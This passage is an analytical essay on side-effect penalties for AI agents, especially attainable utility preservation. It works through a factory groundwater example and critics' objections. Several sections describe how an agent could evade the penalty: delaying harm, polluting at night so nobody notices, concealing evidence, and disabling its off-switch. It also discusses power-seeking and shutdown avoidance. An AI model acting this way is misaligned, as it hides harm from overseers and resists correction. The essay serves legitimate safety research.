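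It is hard to know in advance which variables to include. Krakovna's condition identifies the representations among which the choice doesn't matter, but checking whether a given representation belongs to that group requires the true reward, which a value-agnostic method doesn't have. The condition is therefore useful for diagnosing a failure after somebody has noticed the groundwater, but gives little help to designers who haven't.

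### Beliefs about things nobody can observe

Nayebi's version of AUP handles one kind of missing information that goals over sensory inputs can't, because its auxiliary utilities are functions of the environment's hidden state, which neither the agent nor the human can observe directly. The penalty depends on the expected values of these utilities under the agent's belief about that state.

Suppose the hidden state includes the groundwater, but no instrument measures it. The agent believes there is a 0.95 probability that the groundwater is clean, and predicts that this would fall to 0.05 if it used the ground outlet. If an auxiliary utility is 1 for clean groundwater and 0 for contaminated groundwater, its expected value would fall by 0.9 if the agent used the outlet and would not change if it used the truck. The agent incurs a penalty for the expected damage even if none of its future observations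 would reveal it.

This works because the groundwater is hidden from the sensors but present in the model. A belief covers only the states in the model. If those states describe only the tank and production, the agent has the same belief after using either outlet, so each auxiliary utility has the same expected value for both outlets. The equality proof therefore applies to beliefs as well as to states and observations.

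Nayebi's guarantees depend on the same set of states. His main theorem for many rounds limits the probability that the agent ever acts without approval, lies or takes an irreversible step, even if it has learned its objectives imperfectly. In the theorem, a step is irreversible if the AUP penalty isn't zero. Emptying the tank through any outlet would therefore count if an auxiliary utility depended on the tank, but pouring out the drum would not, because the model doesn't contain the drum. The limit also grows with the error in the learned objectives, but that error is the difference between the learned and the intended objectives on the game's own histories, so it can be zero when both leave out the groundwater.

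His agent has another safeguard: its first priority is to wait for a human to approve each action. A real manager could protect the groundwater by refusing, but only if they knew, or thought to ask, where the ground outlet leads. Within the formal framework, the agent may have no way to warn them. Its third priority is to be truthful, but the sentences available to it describe only the hidden state and its own observation. If the hidden state doesn't include the groundwater, the agent can't mention it, and can truthfully request permission to empty the tank. The proof that people benefit overall assumes that the human refuses any action whose expected utility is lower than that of switching the agent off. But this utility is also a function of the hidden state, so the human in the proof is indifferent to the groundwater too.

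## Can damage to an omitted thing show up through its later effects?

The proof that both outlets of the solvent tank receive the same penalty applies to an agent that calculates its Q-values from a world model. The agents in the gridworld and SafeLife experiments instead learned their auxiliary Q-values from what happened after they acted. In the real world, what happens after an agent acts can depend on the groundwater even if no variable represents it.

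Suppose the factory pumps its cooling water from the same groundwater as the neighbours. The model still tracks only the tank and production. If the agent drains the solvent into the ground, the solvent reaches the pump after k steps and the production line stops for good. One auxiliary goal gives 1 for each step the line is running and 0 once it has stopped. Under this goal, the agent loses 1 per step from step k onwards. At the moment it opens the outlet, that loss is worth

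γ^k / (1 − γ).

If the agent's Q-values reflected this loss, its penalty would be larger for the ground outlet than for the truck, even though neither its goals nor its model includes groundwater.

The loss reflects how much the factory needs clean water and leaves out the neighbours' need. If the factory could buy water elsewhere at a cost of 0.05 per step, the loss would be only a twentieth as large, but the neighbours' well would be just as unusable. The loss would be zero under a random goal that rewards a stopped line, because the agent can stop the line at any time.

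### How quickly a delayed loss fades

Turner and colleagues used a discount factor of 0.97 in SafeLife, lower than the 0.996 of the gridworlds. The choice makes a large difference to a loss that takes time to arrive:

| Delay in steps | Loss with γ = 0.97 | Loss with γ = 0.996 |
|---|---|---|
| 10 | 24.6 | 240 |
| 100 | 1.6 | 167 |
| 200 | 0.08 | 112 |

In the house example, an ordinary move changed the Q-value of a random goal by about a third on average. With a discount factor of 0.97, the permanent loss of a whole production line changes the Q-value by less than that if the loss begins more than about 150 steps later. If a step lasts one second, that is two and a half minutes, but solvent can take months or years to travel through soil. A discount factor closer to 1 would help, but the gridworld agents took longer to learn their Q-values when it was higher.

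An agent that minimises the penalty also has a reason to prefer slow damage. If a deeper outlet delayed the solvent's arrival at the pump from 10 steps to 200, the loss would fall from 24.6 to 0.08. *Towards a New Impact Measure* describes a similar tactic, impact shunting, in which an agent delays an effect until after the period that the penalty covers. That version of AUP divides time into long planning periods called epochs. The penalty captures less long-term impact as an epoch nears its end, which Turner lists as an open problem.

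### Connecting the damage with its cause

Even a large loss may not lower the Q-value of the action that caused it. Q-learning corrects its estimate using only that step's reward and the next state. At the factory, the next model state is an empty tank and a running line, whichever outlet the agent used. The estimates for both outlets therefore move towards the same target.

When the line stops many steps later, the agent lowers its estimate for the state and action just before the stoppage. Over many episodes, the value of having an empty tank and a running line falls to an average over the cases with clean and contaminated groundwater. Both outlets lead to this state, so their Q-values fall by the same amount and the penalty is still the same for both. The penalty can differ only if the delay is one step, because the next model state then shows that the line has stopped.

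Delay isn't always such an obstacle. *Tradeoff between desirable properties for baseline choices in impact measures* (Victoria Krakovna, posting as Vika, 2020) gives the example of an agent that drops a vase from a high-rise building. A simple step-by-step comparison misses the breakage, as it did for the vase on the conveyor belt. But the falling vase is a distinct state, so if the agent can't catch it, Q-learning can pass the loss back from the broken vase to the falling one, and then to the moment the agent let go. The model has no such intermediate states for the solvent between the outlet and the pump, so the loss can't be passed back in the same way.

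Like Turner and colleagues, Vika recommends rollouts for delayed effects. But rollouts can trace delays only within the model. The factory's model has no groundwater in it, so in its rollouts the line keeps running whichever outlet is used. The alternative, Q-learning, responds to the real groundwater but can't trace the delayed loss to its cause.

Some learning rules do better than one-step Q-learning. PPO, which trained the SafeLife agents, usually credits an action with a mixture of later outcomes as well as the next one. A parameter called λ, unrelated to the AUP penalty weight, sets how quickly this credit fades, and Turner and colleagues set it to 0.95. At the factory, the stoppage would show that the agent's estimate one step earlier was wrong. The algorithm would pass that error back to earlier actions, multiplying it by 0.95 for each step in addition to the ordinary discount. If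 Turner and colleagues used λ in the usual way for the auxiliary Q-function, and nothing the agent sees in the meantime separates the two cases, the outlet receives roughly 0.95^(k−1) of the loss after a delay of k steps. This is about 15.5 out of 24.6 for a delay of 10 steps, and about 0.01 out of 1.6 for 100 steps.

Designers could also add a record of the agent's actions to the state. A tank emptied by truck and one emptied into the ground would then be different states, and Q-learning could attribute at least part of the later loss to the outlet that caused it. This repair is promising because it's much easier to record what an agent did than to list everything it might damage. But the agent can still learn only from damage that eventually affects the tank or production.

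### The damage has to happen first

An agent can't learn from real experience what using the ground outlet does unless some agent has used it. In SafeLife, Turner and colleagues froze the auxiliary Q-function before they trained the agent on its task, so any kind of damage that first occurred during that training would not change the Q-values. They also acknowledge that AUP constrains only the policy the agent has learned, so the agent can still make serious mistakes during training.

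Those mistakes don't matter in a game, because every level starts again with its patterns intact. But the first time the agent drains the tank into the ground, it ruins the groundwater for good, and the line will stop even if the agent uses the truck from then on. The agent therefore gets at most one useful trial, and in all its later experience the outlets look equally bad.

Training in a simulator would avoid the damage, but a simulator is also a world model. If its designers left out the groundwater, the line will never stop in simulation, however often the agent drains the tank. Records from other factories would be more useful, since Q-learning can learn from steps that another agent took. But some of those factories would need to have already made the same mistake and kept records long enough to include the consequences.

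Even an agent that has learned the connection may have no reason to limit damage already under way. Vika illustrates this with a car that accelerates towards a red light and a pedestrian. Once the car is moving, it keeps going by default, so the agent incurs no penalty for failing to brake. Similarly, once the solvent is in the ground, it would reach the pump if the agent did nothing, so any incentive to clean it up would have to come from the primary reward.

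### Vases on the other side of the planet

Distance can weaken the penalty much as delay can. In the SafeLife paper, Turner and colleagues acknowledge that an agent may have distant effects that its auxiliary Q-values don't reflect. In the discussion of Vika's post, Turner gave the example of penalising an agent for breaking vases on the other side of the planet, and said those vases would never show up in calculations of optimal value.

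Suppose a goal gives a reward of 1 for every step the agent spends beside an intact vase, and the nearest such vase is n steps away. The agent earns nothing on the way, so its attainable utility is γ^n/(1 − γ). If it breaks the vase by remote control and no other vase is within reach, it loses this amount. The figures in the table above therefore apply to distances as well as delays. With a discount factor of 0.97, a vase 200 steps away adds only 0.08 to the penalty.

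This example depends on what the goal can refer to. If every model state records whether the distant vase is intact, the reward from a random goal over those states can change as soon as the vase breaks, wherever the agent is. But the reward from a goal over the agent's sensory inputs depends on what the agent can observe from where it is or could go. In the same discussion, he concluded that fully preventing side effects would require some semantic structure, meaning information about the kinds of things in the world, because some effects are too far away to reduce the agent's options, and the importance of others, such as a car running over cats rather than pigeons, depends on human values.

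SafeLife provides little evidence about distance. The agent sees a window of 25 by 25 cells centred on itself, so it can reach even the corners in 24 moves if nothing is in the way. A loss that far away still keeps almost half its weight.

### When people react

Contaminated groundwater can affect the agent much sooner through people's reactions than through the water itself. If people would switch the agent off on discovering the contamination, draining the solvent makes every goal less attainable, even goals unrelated to groundwater, because the agent can achieve nothing while it is off.

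In *Towards a New Impact Measure*, Turner calls this an approval incentive. He expects the agent to take great care not to change the probability of a shutdown. This caution would give it "a limited degree of value awareness" even though its goals contain no information about human values. He suggests that people strengthen the incentive by committing not to switch the agent off before the end of the epoch unless they observe bad behaviour or the agent reports that a built-in failsafe has been triggered.

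For example, suppose each auxiliary goal is worth 20 to an agent that stays on, and draining the solvent creates a 50 per cent chance of a shutdown ten steps later. With a discount factor of 0.97, the attainable utility of every goal falls by

0.5 × 0.97¹⁰ × 20 ≈ 7.4.

This signal is strong, and unlike the penalty for breaking the vase in the house example, it doesn't weaken as the number of states grows. However, the random goals contribute little to it, since a single goal that rewards the agent for being switched on would work just as well.

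The reaction affects the penalty only if the agent expects it when it opens the outlet. The 2018 version of AUP predicts from the agent's whole history, so a learned link between the ground outlet and a later shutdown would be enough, even without a variable for groundwater. An agent with no experience of such a shutdown would have to predict it from what it knows about people's objections to pollution, but if it knows that much about groundwater, then groundwater is hardly missing from its model.

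*Towards a New Impact Measure* includes an example in which the agent thinks a shutdown is very unlikely, then sees a human getting ready to switch it off. Shutdown is now the default, so the agent accepts it. People stay in control, which is valuable in itself. But if they are shutting the agent down because it drained the solvent, the groundwater is already contaminated, and the agent incurred no penalty for their reaction when it opened the outlet because it didn't expect one.

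Expecting the reaction isn't always enough either, because attainable utilities assume that the agent will pursue each goal as well as it can. If the agent could disable its off-switch one step after draining the solvent, the best plan for nearly every goal would include doing so, and each goal would lose at most about one step's reward instead of 7.4. The model-free agent failed on the Correction board for the same reason. Rollouts solve this problem if the model predicts the shutdown.

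### If nobody notices

Turner concedes that an agent with an approval incentive might still cause small harms if it were practically certain that people wouldn't find out. This is a serious weakness for omitted variables, because designers who forgot about the groundwater probably aren't testing it.

Suppose people would have a 50 per cent chance of discovering the solvent if the agent drained it by day, but only a 5 per cent chance if it did so at night. Draining it at night reduces the loss for each goal from 7.4 to 0.74 but contaminates the same amount of water. The agent only has to wait until dark, and waiting never incurs a penalty.

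*Towards a New Impact Measure* lists concealment among the ways an agent might get around the penalty. An agent that had already drained the tank would be penalized for destroying the evidence, because that would make a shutdown less likely than doing nothing would. Turner's intent verification check might also stop the agent from building a fence around the outlet beforehand. But draining the tank at night would pass the check, because it empties the tank just as well as draining it by day.

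The penalty also depends on how people react rather than on how much harm they suffer. Suppose the truck wakes the neighbours, whose complaints create a 50 per cent chance of a shutdown, and nobody notices the solvent in the ground. The truck then causes a loss of 7.4 per goal and the ground outlet causes none, so the approval incentive favours the harmful choice. Because AUP counts gains as well as losses, an agent that earned the neighbours' trust by warning them about a leak could incur a penalty for making its shutdown less likely.

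Small changes in the probability of a shutdown could also interfere with ordinary work. Turner expects most actions to cause such changes, if only because the agent's model is uncertain. With goals worth 20, a change of one percentage point could alter each attainable utility by up to 0.2, which is not much less than the effect of an ordinary step in the house example. He hopes this sensitivity will discourage actions people might dislike, but lists the noise it creates as an unsolved problem.

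The gridworld and SafeLife studies didn't test whether approval protects anything. On the Correction board, the shutdown doesn't depend on whether the agent has done any harm. In SafeLife, nobody switches off an agent for destroying green cells.

### Harm that never comes back

Some crustaceans spend their whole lives in aquifers. Suppose that they can suffer, and that the solvent slowly kills them in an aquifer that supplies neither the factory nor anyone else. The production line keeps running, the instruments show nothing unusual, and nobody complains. Whatever the agent does next, it will observe the same things as if it had used the truck. With enough training, its estimates for the two outlets will converge to values that differ from its estimates for waiting by the same amount, regardless of the discount factor or the number of random goals.

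The same can happen to people. A neighbour might drink the water for years and fall ill only after the factory has closed, without anyone tracing the illness to the solvent. A large customer who cancels an order over a bad smell could stop the production line within days. An agent that learns from such effects would be more careful about the smell than about the neighbour's health.

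## Can the goals be drawn without first deciding what matters?

A computer can't draw a random goal until somebody has decided which goals are possible and how likely each one is. In the house example, the designers drew each goal by giving every state its own random reward between 0 and 1. With 1,000 positions, breaking the vase reduced the total reward attainable under a goal by only about 0.12 on average. Suppose the designers instead make each goal the sum of a random reward for the robot's position and a random weight between 0 and 1, which the robot earns at every step while the vase is intact. Breaking the vase then reduces the attainable reward by 0.5 per step on average, or about 125 in total, roughly a thousand times as much as before.

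Both sets of goals are random, and neither contains information about whether people like the vase. But the second set includes a separate term for the vase, so whoever designed it had already decided that the vase was worth counting.

Researchers turned to value-agnostic methods partly to avoid deciding what matters. In *Low Impact Artificial Intelligences*, Armstrong and Levinstein (2017) looked for a general concept of low impact that would stop a powerful AI from changing the world extensively, even if its goal was simple or dangerous. According to Arbital's *Low impact*, the hope is that "have fewer side effects" has a simple core that an agent could learn with a manageable amount of training. A list of bad effects and important variables would have no such core, because what is bad or important depends on people's values. The list could also fail when an AI gained the ability to affect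 something new.

### A bucket of water

In *Reversible changes*, Armstrong (2019) argues that low impact depends on people's values too. He imagines a robot that can reach its destination by wading through a shallow pool. A bucket at the front of the pool holds water with a slightly different balance of salts from the pool's. The fastest route is to run straight through, kicking the bucket into the pool on the way.

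Whether the robot can undo this depends on what people want from the water. Armstrong describes three situations. If it is just a bucket of water, only the rough quantity matters, and the robot can dip the bucket back into the pool. If someone carefully balanced the salts for an industrial purpose, restoring the exact balance takes a lot of difficult work. If the water came from the last bath that somebody's husband took before he died, and the particular molecules matter to the surviving spouse, the loss is permanent.

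Armstrong rejects a general policy of having the robot always walk around the bucket, because almost any action could do large and irreversible harm by the standards of some utility function, and a robot that avoided all such actions would do nothing. The robot has to be able to kick the bucket when nobody cares about the contents and kicking it is worthwhile. Both conditions are human value judgements, so he doesn't see how any measure of low impact could work without some human preferences. He doesn't think it needs all of them, since people with very different values can agree on what counts as low impact.

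The three situations differ physically, because the widow's memories and the factory that needs the brine are both part of the world. A detailed enough model could therefore predict different consequences from the same kick. But a random goal would give the widow's grief no more weight than any other consequence.

### Can random goals tell the buckets apart?

In the discussion of Armstrong's post, Turner replied that a reasonably far-sighted AUP agent would walk around the bucket, since kicking it would disturb most attainable utilities, and that there was no real risk in not kicking it. Walking around the bucket protects the bathwater, but it doesn't help when the robot has to kick the bucket. Krakovna's example was a fire at the other end of the pool. If the designers set a low λ, the robot would accept irreversible changes to put out the fire. But λ applies to the whole penalty, so the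 robot would also become less careful with everything else in its way. Whoever sets λ also has to know that the fire matters more than the water.

Michael Cohen suggested that AUP might distinguish the buckets without any information about people. For most utility functions, he reasoned, the particular atoms don't matter, so spilling the water reduces how well a goal can be achieved by roughly as much as having to replace the mixture would. The penalty would be larger the more expensive the mixture is and the more purposes it serves.

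For example, suppose a third of the goals can't begin until the bucket holds a special brine, which takes 50 steps to prepare. With a discount factor of 0.996, spilling the brine reduces the value of each of those goals by about 18 per cent, or 6 per cent averaged over all the goals. If a tenth of the goals need ordinary pool water, which takes two steps to scoop up, the average loss from spilling it is 0.08 per cent.

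Cohen was very unsure whether AUP would work in this intuitive way. It does if most goals use water for something. But if a goal gives every arrangement of molecules its own random number, the particular atoms matter to every goal, and the brine is no more useful than any other mixture. Cohen's argument also leaves out the bathwater, which other water could replace for any purpose.

Donald Hobson looked for the difference in later events. If someone is going to pour the bucket into a nuclear reactor that will explode unless the salt is exactly right, a tiny change in the water leads to a large change in the world. He proposed comparing outcomes by properties that help to predict the future, such as whether the reactor works, and ignoring the exact positions of particles. Armstrong objected that such physical measures don't match what people accept as a substitute. Someone who just needs a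 liquid would accept purple-tinted alcohol, but the widow would accept no substitute.

Hobson answered that he was relying on future consequences, not human judgement, and that the amount of energy involved would also work as a rough measure of significance. His rule handles the reactor well but works less well for losses that involve little energy, such as the deletion of the only copy of a novel.

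Another participant pointed out that people face the same problem as the robot and use rules of thumb to handle it. For instance, a precious object is unlikely to be left unattended in a cheap-looking container where someone might trip over it. This rule is useful for a robot, but it works only because of how people treat the things they value.

Another reply was that designers would settle the question when they chose what to model. If the system doesn't track salt levels, nobody can give it a goal that involves them. The same commenter added that choosing what to model is already a partial choice of preferences, because it makes some impossible to express. If the model has no variable for salt, the brine is in the same position as the groundwater under the factory.

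### Air molecules and poisonous gas

Adding more variables creates a different problem. In an online discussion Turner started about reasons to be pessimistic, Krakovna said she expected that a value-agnostic penalty in the real world would mostly respond to things nobody cares about, such as heat dissipation, convection currents and the positions of air molecules. Random goals would mostly reward specific arrangements of those molecules.

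A room might be described by 100 features, each of which records whether something is still as it was. Three of them matter to people: an intact vase, a live pet and breathable air. Twenty others record the exact positions of specks of dust too small to see. Each auxiliary goal gives every feature an independent random weight between 0 and 1, and its reward at each step is the sum of the weights of the features that are still unchanged.

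The average weight is 0.5, so if the robot permanently scatters the dust, a goal loses an average of 20 × 0.5 = 10 units per step. If it destroys all three things that matter, a goal loses an average of 3 × 0.5 = 1.5 units per step. Drawing more goals only brings the penalty closer to these averages. Even a single goal loses at most 3 units per step when three features are destroyed, and the chance that it loses less than 3 when 20 are destroyed is under two in a billion.

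Adjusting λ doesn't solve the problem. Suppose the job is worth 1 and the robot can't do it without scattering the dust. If the penalty is the losses per step, the robot will do the job only if λ is below 0.1. Destroying the vase, the pet and the air then adds less than 0.15 to the penalty, so the robot would destroy all three for a shortcut that made the job 15 per cent more valuable.

The result changes if the engineers describe the same room differently:

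| Features available to the goals | Average loss from scattering the dust | Average loss from destroying all three things that matter |
|---|---|---|
| All 100, with a separate feature for each speck | 10 | 1.5 |
| The 20 specks merged into one feature | 0.5 | 1.5 |
| Only what a person can see | 0 | 1.0 |

With the specks merged, the penalty is three times as large for the serious damage as for the dust, although neither the room nor the robot has changed. The third row follows Krakovna's suggestion. An agent that can't perceive air molecules sees all their arrangements as the same, as people do. But people can't always perceive a poisonous gas, as she pointed out, so designers may not want to limit an agent to human senses. In the third row, losing the vase and the pet affects the goals, but the robot could fill the room with gas without increasing the penalty.

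Reducing the number of features isn't enough alone. If the engineers deleted half of them at random, the average losses in the first row would both halve, and the dust would still count far more than everything else. The chance that all three important features would survive is only about 12 per cent. Merging the dust works because it removes differences that don't matter to people, and the easiest way to identify those is to know what people care about. Krakovna thought automatic filtering would be difficult, and that this difficulty might make it impossible to design a measure that is both useful and truly value-agnostic.

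Daniel Filan argued in general terms that the distribution of goals in effect defines a representation of the world. If it differs too much from the one people care about, the penalty will either rule out any realistic action or fail to prevent harm. When Turner asked for a central example, Filan said he had none in mind. The room is a small example, because a high λ prevents the robot from doing its job and a low λ lets it destroy the three things that matter.

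### Effects that nobody can predict

Even a perfect choice of features leaves the problem of chaotic environments, in which walking across a room eventually changes the weather. Filan gave the example of a running computer, whose heat moves particles in the atmosphere and so changes later weather. People also wait for the computer to finish, so they meet different people and have different children. These effects appear even in a model that doesn't track molecules, since any reasonable description of the world records who exists.

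On AXRP, Filan compared a butterfly whose wings change all the weather a year later with a person who deliberately steers a hurricane into a major city. Both change a great deal, but only the second should count as a side effect. He wondered whether anything distinguishes them except that people care about one and not the other.

Prediction may separate them to some extent, because AUP compares expected values and so counts an effect only if the agent can foresee which way it will go. Suppose that opening a window today will affect whether a hurricane hits a city next year, but the agent can't tell how. It predicts a 1 per cent chance of a hurricane whether or not it opens the window, so its Q-values don't change. An agent that knew when to open the window to cause the hurricane would predict a rise from 1 to 100 per cent, and any goal affected by hurricanes would add to the penalty. Hobson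 made a similar argument about a robot that may move freely as long as it is equally likely to cause a hurricane as to prevent one, but may not twitch its elbow in just the right way to cause one.

This works only if the penalty uses predictions as good as those the agent uses to plan. Krakovna noted that people also take responsibility mainly for effects that are easy to predict, but warned that an AI system, unlike a person, could cause butterfly effects on purpose. If the penalty ignored them, the system could use them to achieve its goals. The easiest solution she saw was to limit how well the agent can model the effects of its actions, which would also make it less useful.

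She was less worried that every action leads to a different future. If one goal rewards the presence of vases, breaking a vase makes that goal harder to achieve regardless of the weather. She didn't expect chaotic effects to be an issue with a good set of goals, but the designers still have to choose that set, which was the original problem.

### Objective, safe and useful

Rohin Shah, an AI safety researcher, argued that no measure was likely to be objective, safe and useful all at once. An objective measure doesn't depend on human values, a safe one prevents every catastrophic plan, and a useful one still lets the AI system do things people want.

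Any two of objectivity, safety and usefulness are easy to combine. In a comment on *Towards a New Impact Measure*, Shah gave the example of a penalty that is always 1.01. If the agent's goal can never be worth more than 1, no action is worth taking, so the penalty is objective and perfectly safe. It also met all of Turner's proposed requirements for impact measures except that of corresponding to a natural concept. A penalty of zero is objective and useful, and a penalty based on complete knowledge of human values would be safe and useful.

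Shah's argument that the three conflict begins with AlphaGo, the program that beat the best human players at the board game Go. Most people regard it as harmless, but if people had valued human superiority at games very highly, AlphaGo would have been a catastrophe. A measure that ignores values has to treat the program the same way in both cases. To be safe whatever people valued, the measure would have to block AlphaGo, and similar reasoning applies to almost anything else an AI system might usefully do.

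He also gave a more practical example, the task of designing a robot to care for elderly people. The design would be useful, but it might also help someone build a dangerous AI. He tentatively claimed that an AUP agent either couldn't carry out this task with low impact, or could also cause a catastrophe under some other goal. He thought AUP would by default prevent most interesting plans, and that loosening it enough to allow them would also allow catastrophic ones. Wei Dai, another critic, thought AUP tried to avoid the difficulty by aiming to prevent only catastrophic side effects. An agent safe only in this sense would be unsuitable for ordinary jobs, such as inventing a better widget, because it could still do a lot of lesser damage.

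Turner objected to calling the combination impossible. He had worked on AUP for about two months, and it had already resolved several problems that earlier researchers had found intractable. Shah agreed that he hadn't proved the combination impossible, but thought the claim plausible enough that anyone proposing a measure should explain why it didn't apply. Turner later wrote that Shah's three requirements were about right.

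Krakovna, who had developed a value-agnostic measure herself, said in a 2021 interview on AXRP that a measure probably couldn't be both value-agnostic and useful, and credited Shah with the point. She wasn't sure how much she liked the bucket example. She also didn't think it very important for a measure to be value-agnostic, since designers could put some information about preferences into the representation or the weights. She was uncertain whether this would be easier than learning human values in general, but thought that a separate term for low impact might at least make the agent's reward easier to interpret.

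### Turner's answer

Turner thinks critics who worry about molecules have misunderstood what impact is. In his account, an event has a large impact on someone if it greatly changes their ability to get what they want. Rearranging stars that nobody can ever reach would hugely change the state of the world but make no difference to us. Ruining the Earth would be a much smaller physical change and a far greater loss. He adds that a person who receives a $20,000 bonus would feel the same about it whether or not they knew what matter is made of.

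This is a convincing account of what people mean by impact, and it explains why counting changed molecules gives the wrong answer. But Shah distinguished the theory from the method. The theory concerns a person's ability to achieve what that person really wants, while AUP substitutes the agent's ability to achieve its auxiliary goals. The unreachable stars are unimportant under both, because no goal becomes easier or harder for the agent to achieve. In the bucket case, however, the theory gives the correct answer for the widow because it starts from her wishes, whereas AUP with random goals does not start from them.

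In his notes on the theory, Turner accepts any description of the world that can represent what you care about, which is close to Krakovna's condition on representations. Somebody has to choose such a description before drawing the goals.

Turner also denied that arrangements of air molecules would affect goals over the agent's observations. That is true of molecules the agent can't detect, but the designers still have to choose a distribution of goals. Suppose a camera has 20 pixels whose last digit flickers at random between two values. Each scene can then produce about a million different images. If a goal assigns each image its own random reward between 0 and 1, the average reward for a scene is close to 0.5 whatever the scene shows. Two scenes typically differ by only about 0.0004, so breaking a vase would hardly change the average reward.

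Designers can avoid this by drawing smoother goals, which give similar images similar rewards. But there are many ways to do that, and the gap between the autoencoder and the random projection in SafeLife suggests that the choice can matter.

Abram Demski, who discussed AUP with Turner, kept returning to world states for a related reason. He thought that if the method worked, it would surely be because some of the utility functions estimated the state of the world in roughly human terms. Turner instead expected it to work because very different goals all depend on the agent's power. If Turner is right, the content of the goals may hardly matter.

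### What each side would have to show

The sceptics can't show that no suitable value-agnostic penalty exists, because some fixed formula would correctly rank every action by the values people actually have, without consulting anybody. Shah's AlphaGo example shows only that no useful formula would be safe for every set of values people might have had. To support the stronger conclusion, the sceptics would have to show that designers couldn't find or recognise a suitable formula without information about what people value.

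Supporters of random goals would have to specify a distribution and show that it leaves a gap between useful and catastrophic actions. In the room with merged dust, a limit of 1 on the average loss would let the robot do its job and stop it from destroying all three things that matter, but it would still let the robot destroy any one of them, for an average loss of 0.5. Supporters would also have to justify the choice of features without relying on which ones people value. The natural abstraction hypothesis could help if it is true. It holds that a wide variety of agents will learn to use the same concepts to reason about the world. Designers could then draw goals over those concepts, which might well include vases and gases but probably not one husband's bathwater.

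Shah told Turner that he wouldn't change his mind just because nobody could think of a counterexample. He wanted an argument that covered all possible cases with as few assumptions as possible. Krakovna thought the most informative next step was to test impact measures in environments larger than gridworlds, such as Atari games. The SafeLife study used larger environments, but the same researchers chose how to generate the goals and which damage to measure.

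A stricter test would divide those tasks between two teams. The first would choose the features and the distribution without knowing what the agent was supposed to protect. The second would then choose the hidden harms, including some that were easy to overlook, and a set of useful jobs that changed many unimportant things. If the penalty prevented the harms while the agent still did the jobs, and different first teams got similar results, the sceptics would have much less reason to think that choosing the goals requires knowing what matters.

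## Would limiting the agent's power protect values that no goal represents?

Turner expected random goals to work because very different goals all depend on the agent's power. If so, the agent's ability to achieve a hundred random goals might measure how much it can do in general, even if none of those goals refers to vases or groundwater. Limiting that ability might then prevent the worst outcomes, whatever people value.

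### Catastrophe through power

Turner calls the main premise of this defence the catastrophic convergence conjecture. The conjecture is that if a goal is unaligned, meaning that its best policy is not what people want, that policy tends to be catastrophic, because power helps an agent achieve the goal. A catastrophe for someone is an event that destroys their ability to get what they want. An event that does this to a great many agents at once, such as an asteroid strike, is an objective catastrophe.

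Turner's argument has two steps. First, people who keep control over the future can still achieve much of what they want. Human values are hard to write down, but he thinks people's ability to realise them is less fragile. Much of what they value adds up over places and times, so a loss in one place doesn't prevent them from doing well elsewhere. He contrasts this with an imaginary agent that values only universes in which nobody has ever tied a shoe. The widow's bathwater in Armstrong's example is somewhat similar, but she could lose it and still pursue most other things. Second, an agent normally has a reason to take control from people only if control helps with its own goal.

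Turner allows for exceptions. An agent whose goal is to hurt people needs no further reason to do so, and an agent that mismanages a power grid could start a nuclear war by accident. The conjecture also covers only a single capable agent, not the combined effect of many.

The conjecture makes one claim about how often unaligned goals lead to catastrophe and another about the cause when they do. The defence of AUP needs only the second. Thorstad (2026), in *Instrumental convergence and power-seeking*, mainly disputes the first. He accepts that power would help with many goals, but denies that anyone has shown that a wide range of agents would pursue it until they had permanently disempowered humanity. He writes that money would help with many of his own goals, but that he wouldn't rob a bank even if he could get away with it, because he also values fairness and other people's welfare. An agent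 that places slightly too much value on people drinking green tea is misaligned, but it wouldn't necessarily value that enough to overthrow anyone.

Thorstad also asked the language model GPT-4o whether it would give everyone tumours to speed up cancer research, and it refused for the right moral reasons. This is good evidence that the model recognises the harm, but weaker evidence about what an agent would do when pursuing a goal. Turner had already argued in his thesis that an AI may know what people want and still not do it. If Thorstad is right, a penalty on power has fewer catastrophes to prevent, but it could still prevent the remaining ones.

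### An idealised penalty

In Turner's idealised version of AUP, an agent receives its task reward minus a penalty for changing its own power. This describes what a correct implementation would do but isn't a formula. An agent tasked with making paperclips wouldn't build lots of factories or copy itself, but it could make existing production a little more efficient. Turner considers the idealised version a conceptual solution to measuring impact, and concedes that a gap remains between the concept and a working penalty.

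He also thinks it hardly matters whether the idealised agent's description of the world is reasonable, because the agent regulates its own abilities instead of its physical effects on the world. If so, leaving groundwater out of the model might not matter either. A well-meaning agent that needed a lot of power to stop another dangerous system would face the same penalty as one that wanted the power for itself.

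### Power as average attainable utility

Turner, Smith and colleagues (2019), in *Optimal Policies Tend To Seek Power*, give a formal definition. They start from the average optimal value of a state s, which is the average of V(s) over a distribution of reward functions. This includes the reward for the current state, which the agent can no longer influence, and it usually grows without limit as the discount factor approaches 1. They correct both problems:

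POWER(s) = ((1 − γ)/γ) · E[V(s) − R(s)],

where E is the average over reward functions R, and V is the optimal value function for each R. The result is the discounted average reward per step, from the next step on, for an agent that pursues each goal optimally.

Suppose every state's reward is an independent random number between 0 and 1. An agent that can never leave its current state has a power of 1/2, the average of one such number. If the agent can either stay where it is or move permanently to one other state, its power is 2/3, the average of the higher of two such numbers. If it can reach N states in one step and stay in any of them, its power is N/(N + 1).

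In the earlier house with 1,000 positions, breaking the vase therefore lowers the robot's power only from about 0.9995 to 0.9990, while switching the robot off for good lowers it to 0.5. So power is a very poor measure of broken vases, though it is sensitive to shutdown.

Power also depends on the distribution of goals. Turner and colleagues point out that if the only goal in the distribution rewards reaching a dead end, the agent has the most power at the dead end. On AXRP, Turner described another case, in which goals score the agent's whole history of actions and observations. In a deterministic environment, as many of these goals favour one action as another. If the formal model still lets the agent choose between commands that have no effect after a shutdown, a random goal over histories is as attainable after the shutdown as before. Random goals therefore measure power only if they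 come from a suitable set.

### What the power-seeking theorems prove

The theorems concern optimal policies in Markov decision processes with finitely many states and actions. In these theorems, "most" means most permutations of a reward function, which are the ways of assigning the same rewards to the states.

For example, an agent can end up switched off or in one of three other states, and it stays wherever it ends up. Four different rewards can be assigned to these states in 24 ways. The off state gets the highest reward in six of them, so an agent that maximises its long-run average reward avoids shutdown in the other 18.

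The general theorem compares sets of final states and cycles instead of single states. If the larger set contains a copy of the smaller one, with the states swapped in pairs, and the sets meet some conditions on how they overlap, then at least as many permutations favour ending up in the larger set as in the smaller one. A separate result holds for every discount factor but needs a stricter symmetry. Turner and colleagues use it to suggest that optimal policies tend not to break a vase straight away, because breaking it would leave fewer options.

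Counting permutations doesn't show how likely designers are to write each goal, and Turner and colleagues acknowledge that designers usually try to write good ones. Real agents are also rarely optimal and rarely see the whole state. Turner later extended the results to many other kinds of decision-making procedures.

Optimal agents don't always maximise their power, either. On AXRP, Turner imagined an agent that can teleport to every place on Earth except one. It could use a step to get an upgrade that would let it reach the last place too, but for most destinations it does better to teleport there immediately.

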